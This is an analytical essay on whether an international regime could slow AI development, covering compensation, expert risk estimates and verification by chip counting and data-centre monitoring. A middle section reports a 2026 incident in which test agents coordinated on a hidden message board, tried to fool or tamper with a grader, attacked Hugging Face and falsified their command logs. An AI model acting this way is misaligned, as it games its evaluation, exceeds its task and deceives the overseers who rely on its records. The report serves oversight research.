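The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites and helps countries use nuclear energy peacefully. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections. In return, Article IV commits members to the fullest possible exchange of technology for peaceful uses. A member can withdraw with three months' notice, and its scientists keep the knowledge they have gained.

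John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Only nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is probably part of the reason, but so are American alliances, which protect many of the countries that could most easily have built a bomb.

The exchange also has a drawback. India, which never joined the treaty, made its first nuclear explosive in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. North Korea joined in 1985, withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* describes a lively debate over whether the regime built around the IAEA has done more harm than good. In The Economist's *Arms race would start a nuclear chain reaction*, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, concedes that the regime failed to stop several countries but calls it "one of the last points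 of stability that we have."

A similar bargain over AI would have to separate the technology the leader shares from the technology the follower gives up. With nuclear power, inspectors can tell the two apart by measuring enrichment, since power reactors mostly run on uranium far less enriched than a weapon needs. But an AI model that is good at ordinary programming is also good at AI research. In the two-country model of *Output Insecurity and Ownership Disputes as Barriers to Technology Diffusion* (2022), where each country divides its resources between production and arms, the technological leader may refuse to transfer a general-purpose technology at all.

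### What the leader could pay with

Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, sort the possible payments into development resources such as computing power, access to finished AI systems, and a share of the proceeds. Many proposals for sharing AI's benefits aim to help poorer countries. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, for example, worry that AI's current path will exclude billions of people. A payment to a rival has to meet stricter conditions, because the follower won't trust a payment the leader can easily take back, and the leader won't offer one that helps the follower race.

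| Payment | Can the leader withdraw it? | Does it speed up the follower's own race? |
|---|---|---|
| Online access to a model | Yes, at once | Somewhat, if the follower uses it for AI research |
| A full copy of a model | No | Yes |
| A copy locked inside secure chips | No, if the locks are designed that way | Less than a full copy |
| Rented computing power | Yes, at once | Yes, unless it can only run finished models |
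| Looser export controls | Only future deliveries | Yes, probably the most |
| Money or a share of revenue | Only future payments | Indirectly |

*Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power roughly unchanged, from power-sharing, which shifts it. It argues that benefits alone may not persuade China to stop developing very advanced AI, because the United States could later break the deal and keep complete control of a powerful technology. Power-sharing would therefore reassure China most, but it is also the concession Washington would least like to make.

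#### Access to models

Online access is cheap to provide, but the leader can monitor it, slow it down or cut it off at any time, so it is a weak guarantee for a country that has given up its own programme. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers two ways for the members of a joint project to use the model they train. Users could reach it directly online, or the project could transfer it to a licensed organisation in each member state, which could adapt it and offer it to users there. A transferred copy is much harder to take back, but a government that had one could study it and use it to build something better.

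The leader could limit that risk by sharing older models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which the United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips and a system that can do almost all remote work. China threatens war, and the two sides reach a deal that mostly restrains the United States. The deal might also give China the previous generation of models or a direct share of American growth. Older models would be valuable to China in that scenario because it is so far behind, but they would be worth much less to China in 2026, when its developers are already close to the American frontier.

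*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes chips with built-in security that can verify or restrict how their owners use them. A leader could put a model on another state's chips so that the state could use it privately but couldn't copy it or remove its safeguards, and the leader couldn't take it back. This arrangement comes closest to passing both tests, though the follower could still use the model to help with its own research. The chips' security would also have to withstand a determined government with the chips in its own laboratories.

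#### Computing power and export controls

A follower under export controls probably wants computing power most, but giving it more is dangerous. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between two leading AI powers in which one might secretly resume development. In its model, a follower that is six months behind takes 12 months to catch up, but only 4.4 months if it has as much computing power as the leader. Deterring it then requires about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Giving the follower chips could therefore persuade it to join the regime but make the regime much harder to enforce.

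Looser export controls are an unusual form of compensation because American chip companies would profit from them. The leader gives up some of its advantage instead of money. Washington can stop future sales, but it can't easily recover chips already in Chinese data centres. Chipmaking equipment would be an even more lasting concession. Rented access to data centres elsewhere is easier to withdraw, and *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests limiting it to running existing models, or using future hardware controls to allow only small training runs. These restrictions make the offer safer for the leader but less attractive to the follower.

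The follower could also receive a way to stop the leader. The proposal for secure chips includes a mutual veto that would let each bloc disable much of the other's AI computing power by withholding an operating licence. The proposal predicts that states would rarely use the veto, but the threat would give a lagging state leverage to demand that the leader slow down or share technology. This would preserve the follower's bargaining power without bringing it closer to the frontier. The leader would have to accept that a rival could switch off much of its AI industry, even in a dispute unrelated to safety.

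#### Money

Money is less directly useful than chips to a follower that wants to race, especially if export controls limit what it can buy. A single large payment is hard to take back, but the follower could accept it and resume racing. Regular payments give the follower a reason to keep complying, but leave it dependent on the leader's goodwill. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful countries could use benefits to coerce weaker ones, and mention shares in AI companies among the options. Shares wouldn't fully protect China, because a government can freeze foreign-owned property, as Western governments did with about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022.

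### Making the winner pay

A payment from whoever wins the race to whoever loses it would also reduce the temptation to cheat. In the first section's example of two equal rivals, a lone racer expected 95.2 and mutual restraint was worth 68.6. If the winner had to give the loser 20, a lone racer would expect only 81.6, and restraint would still be worth 68.6. The gain from cheating would fall from 26.6 to 13, and the penalty needed to deter it from 38 to about 19. To remove the temptation without any penalty, the winner would have to pay about 39, which would leave the winner and loser almost equal.

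The loser would have to collect this payment from a country that had just won the AI race. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests backing the deal with treaties, international oversight, and assets held in escrow by a third party, which a side would lose if it broke the deal. The two sides could also move in small, reversible steps. China might halt some of its frontier work without dismantling its programme, so that it could restart if the United States broke its word.

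These methods work only while the leader still has something to lose. A country with a decisive lead might not care about its reputation, the assets in escrow or even the threat of nuclear retaliation. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) leaves for further research the question of what recourse would exist if one party had sole control of AI development and broke an agreement. *Sharing the AI Windfall* doesn't solve the problem either, and adds that other states may refuse every deal if they merely believe the United States could reach such a position. A careful follower would want much of its payment before the race was decided, in a form the winner couldn't take back.

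## How large the danger is compared with the prize

Whether a leader should accept the sacrifices that restraint requires, and whether a follower will, depends on the chance of disaster and the size of the winner's advantage. The examples so far have used invented figures for both. Real estimates exist, but they differ so much that one well-informed government could consider a regime worthwhile while another considers the same regime a waste.

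### What experts expect

Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. They asked most respondents, in one of three wordings, for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species."

| What would cause it | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
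| Human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

In the first section's example, the regime was worth joining for anyone who put the chance of disaster in a race above about 14%. A government that went by the researchers' median answer of 5% would refuse to join, while one that went by their mean answer of 16.2% would join. The mean is higher because a minority of researchers gave very high answers.

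The wording of the question also affects people's estimates more than it should. The median estimate for extinction from losing control of AI was twice the median for extinction from AI in general, even though the first is only one of the ways the second could happen and so can't be more likely. Grace and colleagues cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of the risk differed almost a millionfold depending on how the researchers asked. Only 15% of the people Grace and colleagues invited to their own survey took part.

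Some of the disagreement is about what "doom" means. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. But definitions can't explain the gap between Roman Yampolskiy, a safety researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist who puts it at effectively zero. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that many AI experts know little about the core ideas of AI safety. In Grace and colleagues' survey, researchers who had thought more about the risks tended to give higher numbers. Learning about the danger may make people worry, or worried people may choose to read about it. Such self-selection can be strong. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*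 (2026), the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a similar question before the event began.

When University College London researchers asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI, only about 3% named a threat to human existence, as Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* This is compatible with the earlier result, because somebody who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction can still worry more about the misuse of AI, which is already happening.

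None of these questions measures how much restraint under a regime would reduce the danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models an extreme case in which one player's decision to wait does not reduce the chance of a global catastrophe, so even an enormous danger gives that player no reason to hold back.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) comes closest to measuring the difference. In May and June 2026, the institute asked a panel of AI experts for the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The experts answered once for a world where AI progresses slowly and once for a world where it matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030. The last column below applies their median answers to the two equal rivals in the first section. It shows the most each rival could lose through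 restraint before racing became the better choice.

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Highest acceptable cost of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.7 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 3.2 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 6.5 |

With the first section's invented figures, that limit was 14.7. On the median expert's figures, a regime is worth joining only if it requires fairly little sacrifice, and a politician who looks no further than 2030 would sacrifice almost nothing for it. The calculation is rough because it attributes the whole difference between the two worlds to the regime and leaves out any loss of control that doesn't kill people on that scale.

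### What the agents did in July 2026

The panel finished answering about a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The best account of the attack is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research group.

OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of how well they exploit software flaws. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but they noticed traces of each other in a shared store of software packages. One agent used the store to set up a message board, where roughly 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days.

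Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answers. But they believed the automated grader would read their records and disqualify any agent that hadn't found the answer in the intended way, though OpenAI doesn't seem to have built such a check. Hundreds of agents therefore worked together on ways to fool the grader or tamper with it, and some risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the rest. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, and it seems their main aim was to learn how the grader worked. Agents also learned to make their records show a different command from the one they had run. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained small falsifications of this kind.

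The agents were trying to pass a test, and nothing in the findings suggests a plan to seize power. The incident is alarming because they organised themselves on this scale without being told to cooperate, and many took part despite recognising that the attack was outside their task. It is strong evidence that today's training can produce this behaviour, but weak evidence about how much damage a more capable group would do.

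The investigation had limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to read the transcripts. They also allowed OpenAI to remove confidential information, though they say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive and wanted the access and editorial independence that American transport accident investigators have.

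IFP, an American think tank, notes that Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have since reported similar but less complex incidents. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), AI laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments.

### What the people in charge believe

The heads of the leading American laboratories now say the danger justifies some restraint. IFP lists Altman, Amodei and Hassabis among those who would support managing the pace of development, and over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies have asked the US government to prepare for it. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

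The American government worries mostly about losing the AI race. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in June 2026 that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn*, 2026). Trump, who dismisses the alarms about AI, has warned that excessive regulation could let China win (IBTimes UK, *Donald Trump Claims Overregulation Will Allow China To Beat US*, 2025). He has also said in an interview that the United States is ahead "by a lot" (Washington Examiner, *Trump says the US leads the AI race with China*). Someone who believed that the lead was long and the danger serious would have good reason to slow down, since the leader would probably win anyway. Trump's view of the danger is therefore a bigger obstacle to slowing down than his view of the race.

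Xi has said that AI must develop under human control, which is compatible with almost any policy. China's conduct offers a little more evidence. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cited research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no evidence in Chinese rhetoric or investment that China was racing to AGI. According to JPMorganChase (2026), the United States expects frontier capability to bring a lasting strategic advantage, while China expects more from adoption, scale and the use of AI in physical systems. If that is right, China would lose less than the United States from a limit on the most advanced models.

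Public statements are poor evidence of private belief, though. As the last section's bargaining example showed, a government that seems unworried can ask for a larger payment, so Trump would have some reason to play down the danger even if he took it seriously. The chief executive of a leading laboratory has some reason to play it up, because the laboratory can gain from a slowdown that preserves its lead.

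### How far ahead the United States is

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one index of capability. On that index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. In April, CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. Hassabis estimated a gap of six months in January, and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment estimated six to 18, according to PolitiFact's *Trump says the US leads China by a lot in AI*.

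The gap looks much smaller or much larger on other measures. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives a difference of 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models. This is consistent with the figure of seven months, because two models can have similar test scores even if one reached that level much earlier. But British and American government testers found a wide gap in hacking ability. ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed* (2026) reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on a cyber test on which leading American models averaged 76.2%. Kimi K3 did not run code of its choice on the target in any of 41 tasks, while leading American models did so in 20. A country can therefore nearly match the leader in general ability while lagging well behind in a skill with military uses.

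The general gap stays small partly because of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Anyone who can use the leader's model online can collect its answers, so each advance the leader sells also helps its rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add an argument from Miles Brundage and a co-author that catching up with the frontier is easier than advancing it if more computing power and data bring diminishing returns. Openly released models also help followers, and the best of these have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January, according to Epoch AI (2026). But distillation works only on models that the leader lets others use. If the leader kept its best systems for its own research, followers would have to steal them or make the same discoveries themselves.

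#### How automated research could widen the gap

Suppose the leader automates its research and begins to progress ten times as fast, while the follower reaches the same stage seven months later. In those seven months, the leader makes almost six years of progress at its old rate. The follower is still seven months behind by the calendar, but the gap in capability is ten times as large. If automation only doubled the leader's speed, the gap would grow to 14 months of progress at the old rate.

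IFP's review finds stronger evidence that AI can automate AI research than that this automation will make AI improve faster. In one open-ended safety research project, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers given a similar amount of time. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation of AI research by 2028, and a simple METR forecast has AI doing more than 99% of the tasks by 2032. The evidence for faster improvement is mixed. Anthropic's own tests show its recent Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speedup as of August 2026. Amodei dates the acceleration to roughly this summer, so tests up to August could have caught only its beginning. IFP also thinks full automation might only sustain the present trend.

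### Whether a lead could become decisive

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that coming first would let a country dominate the others. They cite the theft of models and sabotage by rivals, as well as the work of Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who conclude from the history of earlier general-purpose technologies that AI is unlikely to bring quick military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having many important weapons, such as drones, and slow progress in robotics limits how fast even a very clever AI could build them. They concede that better algorithms could avoid the diminishing returns from computing power and data. To dominate nuclear powers, a country would also have to overcome their deterrents. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that analysts disagree about whether AI could make that possible.

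The best reply is economic, and comes from another RAND report. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, asks when an early lead in AGI grows by itself. Sytsma models a leader and a follower that differ in the quality of their technology, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Wider use produces data that improves the technology, and better technology leads to wider use. When hardware is plentiful, this loop makes the gap grow if

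βρ > λ₁λ₂,

where β is how strongly use improves technology, ρ is how strongly better technology increases use, and λ₁ and λ₂ are the rates at which the gaps in technology and use would otherwise close. If both gaps close at 20% a year, the right side is just 0.04, so β and ρ only have to exceed 0.2 each. A leader could therefore pull away even without AI that improves itself. It could also reinvest its extra income in hardware that its rival can't afford.

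In 4,000 simulations with widely varying assumptions, the economies converged in only 20% to 24% of runs, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment adjusted. In 39% to 62%, the leader's income was at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. This supports racing less strongly than it seems to, because 96% of these extreme cases involved self-improving AI, which Sytsma's range of assumptions makes more likely than not. Given that range, roughly 78% of the runs with self-improving AI must have reached the hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the others. The simulations are therefore much better evidence of what follows from self-improving AI than of how likely it is. Even with self-improving AI, the hundredfold gap took about ten years on average, far longer than the months Aschenbrenner expects a decisive lead to need.

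Sytsma also assumes that nobody loses control of AI. That is reasonable when estimating the winner's advantage, but a government that looked only at this estimate would overestimate what it could expect to gain from a race.

The leader would also have to stop its technology from spreading. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow everyone else, but only with a concerted effort to prevent this spread. American AI companies would want to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are, and foreign firms would learn from them. A commenter on the LessWrong version replies that leaks and spying happen at human speed, so they couldn't keep up with a country progressing 100 times as fast as normal.

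American policy doesn't consistently aim at that kind of dominance. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reports that the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan measures success by market share, which favours selling American technology widely, even to China. The export controls that Amodei supports would restrict such sales. Selling as widely as possible may make a country rich, but it makes a permanent lead over its customers harder to achieve.

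How bad losing looks also depends on how others expect the winner to behave. Foreign governments may fear most that the United States would use a decisive advantage to threaten their survival, which *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) calls "trampling". If the United States could convince them that it wouldn't, losing would look less terrible and they would have less reason to race, even if the technology stayed the same.

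### How a good regime gets refused

An actor that thinks the danger is small sees little benefit in restraint to weigh against what it would give up. That is why the government in the first section, which put the chance of disaster at 5%, refused the regime, even though both rivals would gain from it if the true chance was 20%.

When every powerful actor has to agree, the most sceptical one determines whether there is an agreement. Between 41% and 51% of the researchers in Grace and colleagues' survey, depending on the wording, put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more. Suppose leaders will sign only if they hold this view, and each is independently as likely to hold it as those researchers. The chance that two leaders would both sign is then between 17% and 26%, and the chance that five would all sign is only about 1% to 4%. Real leaders' views aren't independent, because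 they talk to one another and hear the same news. Even so, average opinion could move a long way without producing an agreement.

Agreement about the danger might not be enough either. Grace and colleagues also asked researchers what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower pace and 38% a faster one.

IFP suggests a way around some of this disagreement. Governments could agree now on thresholds for automated AI research and slow the risky work only if the research crosses them. Suppose two governments agree that a race would have a 30% chance of disaster if research passes a certain speed and a 2% chance if it never does. The worried government thinks there is a 64% chance of passing that speed, and the sceptical one thinks there is a 10% chance. The worried government therefore puts the overall chance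 of disaster at about 20%, and the sceptical one puts it at about 5%.

The sceptic would still reject immediate restraint. But if the rules applied only above the threshold, each side would gain 12.6 if they took effect and lose nothing if they didn't. Signing would be worth about 8.1 to the worried government and 1.3 to the sceptic. The worried government would prefer this to immediate restraint, which it values at 4.5, because it would avoid restraint that turned out to be unnecessary. The arrangement works only if both sides can see the threshold coming and slow down before the disaster. It also would have no value to a government that thinks AI would be safe at any speed.

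### Whether the evidence will come in time

Shared evidence can push people's estimates of a risk further apart. Suppose a race is either dangerous, with a 50% chance of disaster, or harmless. The sceptic gives the dangerous case a 5% chance and the worried government gives it 50%, so they put the overall risk at 2.5% and 25%. Then an incident occurs that is three times as likely if racing is dangerous as if it is harmless. Their estimates rise to about 7% and 37.5%, which widens the gap. A second such incident raises them to about 16% and 45%, and the sceptic's estimate now passes the 14% that makes the first section's regime worth joining.

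The incident won't change the sceptic's mind if the sceptic thinks it was an ordinary security failure, just as likely in either case, which is why investigations matter. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes the questions METR wants answered, such as whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would remove the cause. A full investigation could take weeks or months. An American company's control over what investigators publish would be a particular problem if the evidence were meant to persuade Beijing.

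A disaster large enough to persuade almost anyone may come too late. The institute's experts see a 62% chance that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. If such an event happens, they see a one-in-four chance that it will come by 2031. Together, those figures imply only about a 16% chance by 2031, three years after leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect to have fully automated AI research. But governments may not wait for a disaster. The same experts see a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

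In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. The falsified records are one reason to take that possibility seriously. The agents' attempts at falsification were small and investigators found them, but more capable agents with the same motives might leave records that looked normal. Governments could then infer very little from the absence of further incidents.

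Proof that AI research was accelerating would probably come sooner than a disaster, but it wouldn't clearly strengthen the case for restraint. The institute's experts thought rapid progress would make a catastrophe about five times as likely. In Sytsma's simulations, self-reinforcing progress also made a hundredfold economic lead far more likely. If a government saw a takeoff beginning, both the danger of a race and the benefit of winning it would be greater, and whoever was ahead would give up the most by stopping.

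Waiting for that proof would also hurt the follower. Sytsma tested what the follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. When AI was improving itself, even a strong campaign to deny the leader chips and hold back its growth prevented the hundredfold gap in only 12% of cases. Acting earlier worked much better, but while the gap was still small, it would be hard to tell whether the leader was pulling away.

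## Whether cheating can be seen before it pays

Threats and withheld payments deter cheating only if rivals notice it in time. Inspectors with unlimited access would probably notice a lot of it. But a government that let them in would also reveal many things unrelated to cheating to its rival, and it may prefer having no agreement to revealing them.

### What else inspectors learn

The world spent about 2.2% of its output on armed forces in 2016, although rivals could often keep the same balance of power for less by agreeing to limit their arms. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) examines why they seldom do. A state can prove its compliance by opening its territory to inspectors, so fear of secret cheating can't fully explain why agreements are rare. States often refuse inspections because inspectors looking for forbidden weapons also learn about their other forces.

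In their model, one state can arm and the other can monitor it. A deal must meet a transparency requirement, which is that the monitoring state is likely enough to detect arming to deter it. It must also meet a security requirement, which is that the monitoring state doesn't learn so much that it would rather attack, or arm itself, than keep the deal. Sometimes the monitoring needed for transparency is more than security allows, and then no deal is possible even if both sides would gain from one.

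Suppose either of the two equal developers from the first section faces a penalty of 50 if caught cheating. To deter B, A needs at least a 53.2% chance of catching it, because 0.532 × 50 equals the 26.6 that B gains by cheating. But A's inspectors also learn how B builds its models, which would help A in a race. If that knowledge raised A's chance of winning above about 57%, A would expect more from a mutual race than the 68.6 it gets from mutual restraint. The table gives invented figures for three levels of inspection.

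| What A inspects | Chance of catching B | A's chance of winning a later race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and sales records | 40% | 50% | B cheats |
| Data centres | 60% | 54% | Both keep the deal |
| B's whole laboratory | 90% | 65% | A leaves and races |

If visits to data centres raised A's chance to 58%, none of the three would work. Mutual inspection could cancel out some of these gains between equals, but a leader's rival would learn more from inspections than the leader would.

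One of Coe and Vaynman's cases is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use them to overthrow Saddam Hussein. American intelligence had missed much of Iraq's earlier weapons work, so it attributed the lack of evidence to good concealment. The United States invaded in 2003 and found no such weapons. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could monitor, but not armies or air forces. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed its military weaknesses.

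In the model, a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed whether a state was complying and nothing else, even if a cheater could quickly build a decisive weapon. With perfect monitoring, a cheater would get no more of a head start than it would have had without the deal. This is a good answer to Aschenbrenner's claim that a decisive prize makes a treaty hopeless, but it requires the other side to see the cheating almost at once.

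How much inspectors learn by accident depends on which sites they have to visit. Coe and Vaynman contrast producing nuclear material, which needs a few large plants, with assembling it into weapons, which could happen at many military bases. Training a frontier model is more like producing the material, while research into better algorithms is more like assembling the weapons.

### Why AI is a hard case

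In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) sort 24 military technologies by two properties. One is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones, which determines how closely inspectors must look. The other is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how much inspectors will see beyond what they need to check.

A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside. But nuclear technology has few uses, so a visit reveals little about a country's other forces. Ships are widely used, but a battleship doesn't look like a cargo vessel, so states could limit battleships without inspections. A technology falls into the "dead zone" when it is widely used and its military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart. Negotiators have limited almost none of the technologies there,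 and failed with drones, cyberweapons and anti-satellite weapons. Vaynman and Volpe expect them to fail with AI too.

Their forecast is about controlling military uses of AI. A cap on the size of all training runs would avoid part of the problem, because inspectors would need to know how much computing power went into a model but not what the model was for. They would still have to deal with data centres that may serve hospitals, banks and armies at once. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, similarly think five years of serious effort could make rules on data-centre computation verifiable, while rules on AI weapons would still be verifiable only to a limited extent.

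Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states limit how they use AI instead of what they build, but they concede that a state could then respond only after the damage was done. A late response might be tolerable for a cyberattack but wouldn't help much against loss of control.

### How much delay a regime can survive

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies can slow down together partly because each sees immediately if the other speeds up. In an extension, new systems stay hidden for a fixed lag L, until their developer releases them. A company that cheats can race for that long while its rival, unaware, keeps to the slower pace. Once the rival finds out, both race forever.

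With a constant hazard λ above the safety threshold, cheating is worth

(1 − e^(−aL))/a + e^(−aL)/b,

where a = r − α + βg + λ and b = r − α + β + λ. The first term is the profit the cheater makes while its rival still paces, and the second is its profit after the rival responds. As before, α and β are the rates at which a firm's profits grow with its own progress and shrink with its rival's, r is the discount rate and g is the speed of safety work.

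In the example with α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = ½ and λ = 0.9, a is 2.4 and b is 2.9. Cheating is worth 0.345 if the rival notices immediately and 0.417 if it never does, while pacing is worth 0.40. Cheating and pacing are worth the same when the lag L is about 0.61. Fudenberg and Koh call this limit L*, and pacing can't last if the lag is any longer.

One unit of time is how long a company racing at full speed needs to add one unit of capability. The unit has no fixed length in months in the model, but if it is a year, the limit is a little over seven months. During that time the cheater advances at full speed and its rival at half speed, so the cheater builds a lead of 0.30 units, or nearly four months of full-speed work. The lead lasts and makes the cheater's profits about 36% higher than if both had started racing at the same time.

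The limit depends heavily on the danger:

| Hazard | Longest lag that allows pacing | Lead a cheater could build |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| 1 or more | Any | Not limited by the lag |

As before, pacing fails below a hazard of 0.5 no matter how much the companies can see. At a hazard of 1 or above, pacing can survive any detection lag, though a mutual race is still possible. The longest lag it can survive grows about sevenfold as the hazard rises from 0.6 to 0.9, so two companies with modestly different estimates of the danger could disagree greatly about how much inspection they need.

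The time limit depends on speed as much as on danger. If automated research made everything in the example ten times as fast, a limit of seven months would shrink to about three weeks.

The real limit is probably shorter than the model's, because in the model a hidden system earns nothing and endangers nobody before its release. AI companies already use unreleased systems to help build the next ones, and the attack on Hugging Face showed that a system can do harm before any customer uses it.

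### What each tool would reveal

To check compliance with a limit on AI development, governments would need to know where the chips are, how their owners use them and what the resulting models can do, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Four kinds of inspection would each give governments part of the information they need.

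| Tool | What it reveals | How fast | What it exposes | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Chips missing from the declared total | Weeks to months | Sales records and the location of data centres | Usable soon for new chips, harder for old ones |
| Monitoring data centres | Forbidden work on declared chips | During the work or after an agreed delay | Little with good encryption, much more with human inspectors | Simple devices perhaps in months, a full system in years |
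| Evaluators inside companies | The abilities of unreleased models | Almost immediately | Company secrets, to a third party | Needs only the company's consent or a law |
| Inspecting whole laboratories | Forbidden research and training | As soon as inspectors spot it | Nearly everything, to a rival state | Needs political agreement but no new technology |

#### Counting chips

AI chips are easier to count than most dangerous things because so few companies can make them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, note that Nvidia designs the vast majority. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Auditors could compare these companies' records with the chips that each country declares. This would show whether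 any chips were missing, but not where they were or what they were being used for.

Scher and colleagues at MIRI have drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead. It would stop progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades. This is much stricter than pacing, but a milder regime could borrow the treaty's procedures. Within 120 days, each country would move every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals.

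Each government would also give the treaty's technical body a register of the chips in these clusters, listing their locations, network connections and, where available, serial numbers. The government would update the register at least every 90 days and announce any transfer of AI chips 14 days in advance. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction.

Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could find large data centres within days or weeks. Chips made in China are a bigger problem. In 2025 Scher and colleagues described the Chinese supply chain as emerging, but Meituan's model shows that it is already useful. Records from Nvidia and TSMC will cover less of China's total each year, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories too.

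#### Monitoring data centres

The draft treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Further training of existing models could use up to 10²³ operations. Before any run above 10²², the developer would have to show the code and data to American and Chinese inspectors at the site and get their written approval.

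The amount of computation is a crude measure of danger. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that governments might ideally approve each project based on a safety case, an argument that the system is safe, but it uses computation instead because safety research is too immature. Nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it exists.

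Inspectors could check what the chips are doing by installing cameras, measuring electricity, heat and network traffic, and rerunning a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. They could also connect the chips with slow cables, which would largely prevent training because, with the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections than running a finished model. If inspectors couldn't be sure what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch those chips off.

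Human inspectors in a data centre may see a lot that their government shouldn't know. Harack and colleagues describe a more private method:

1. As the data centre works, its equipment produces a short code for each piece of data, including the programs it runs. The code identifies the data without revealing it.
2. The owner later sends the data to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and inspected.
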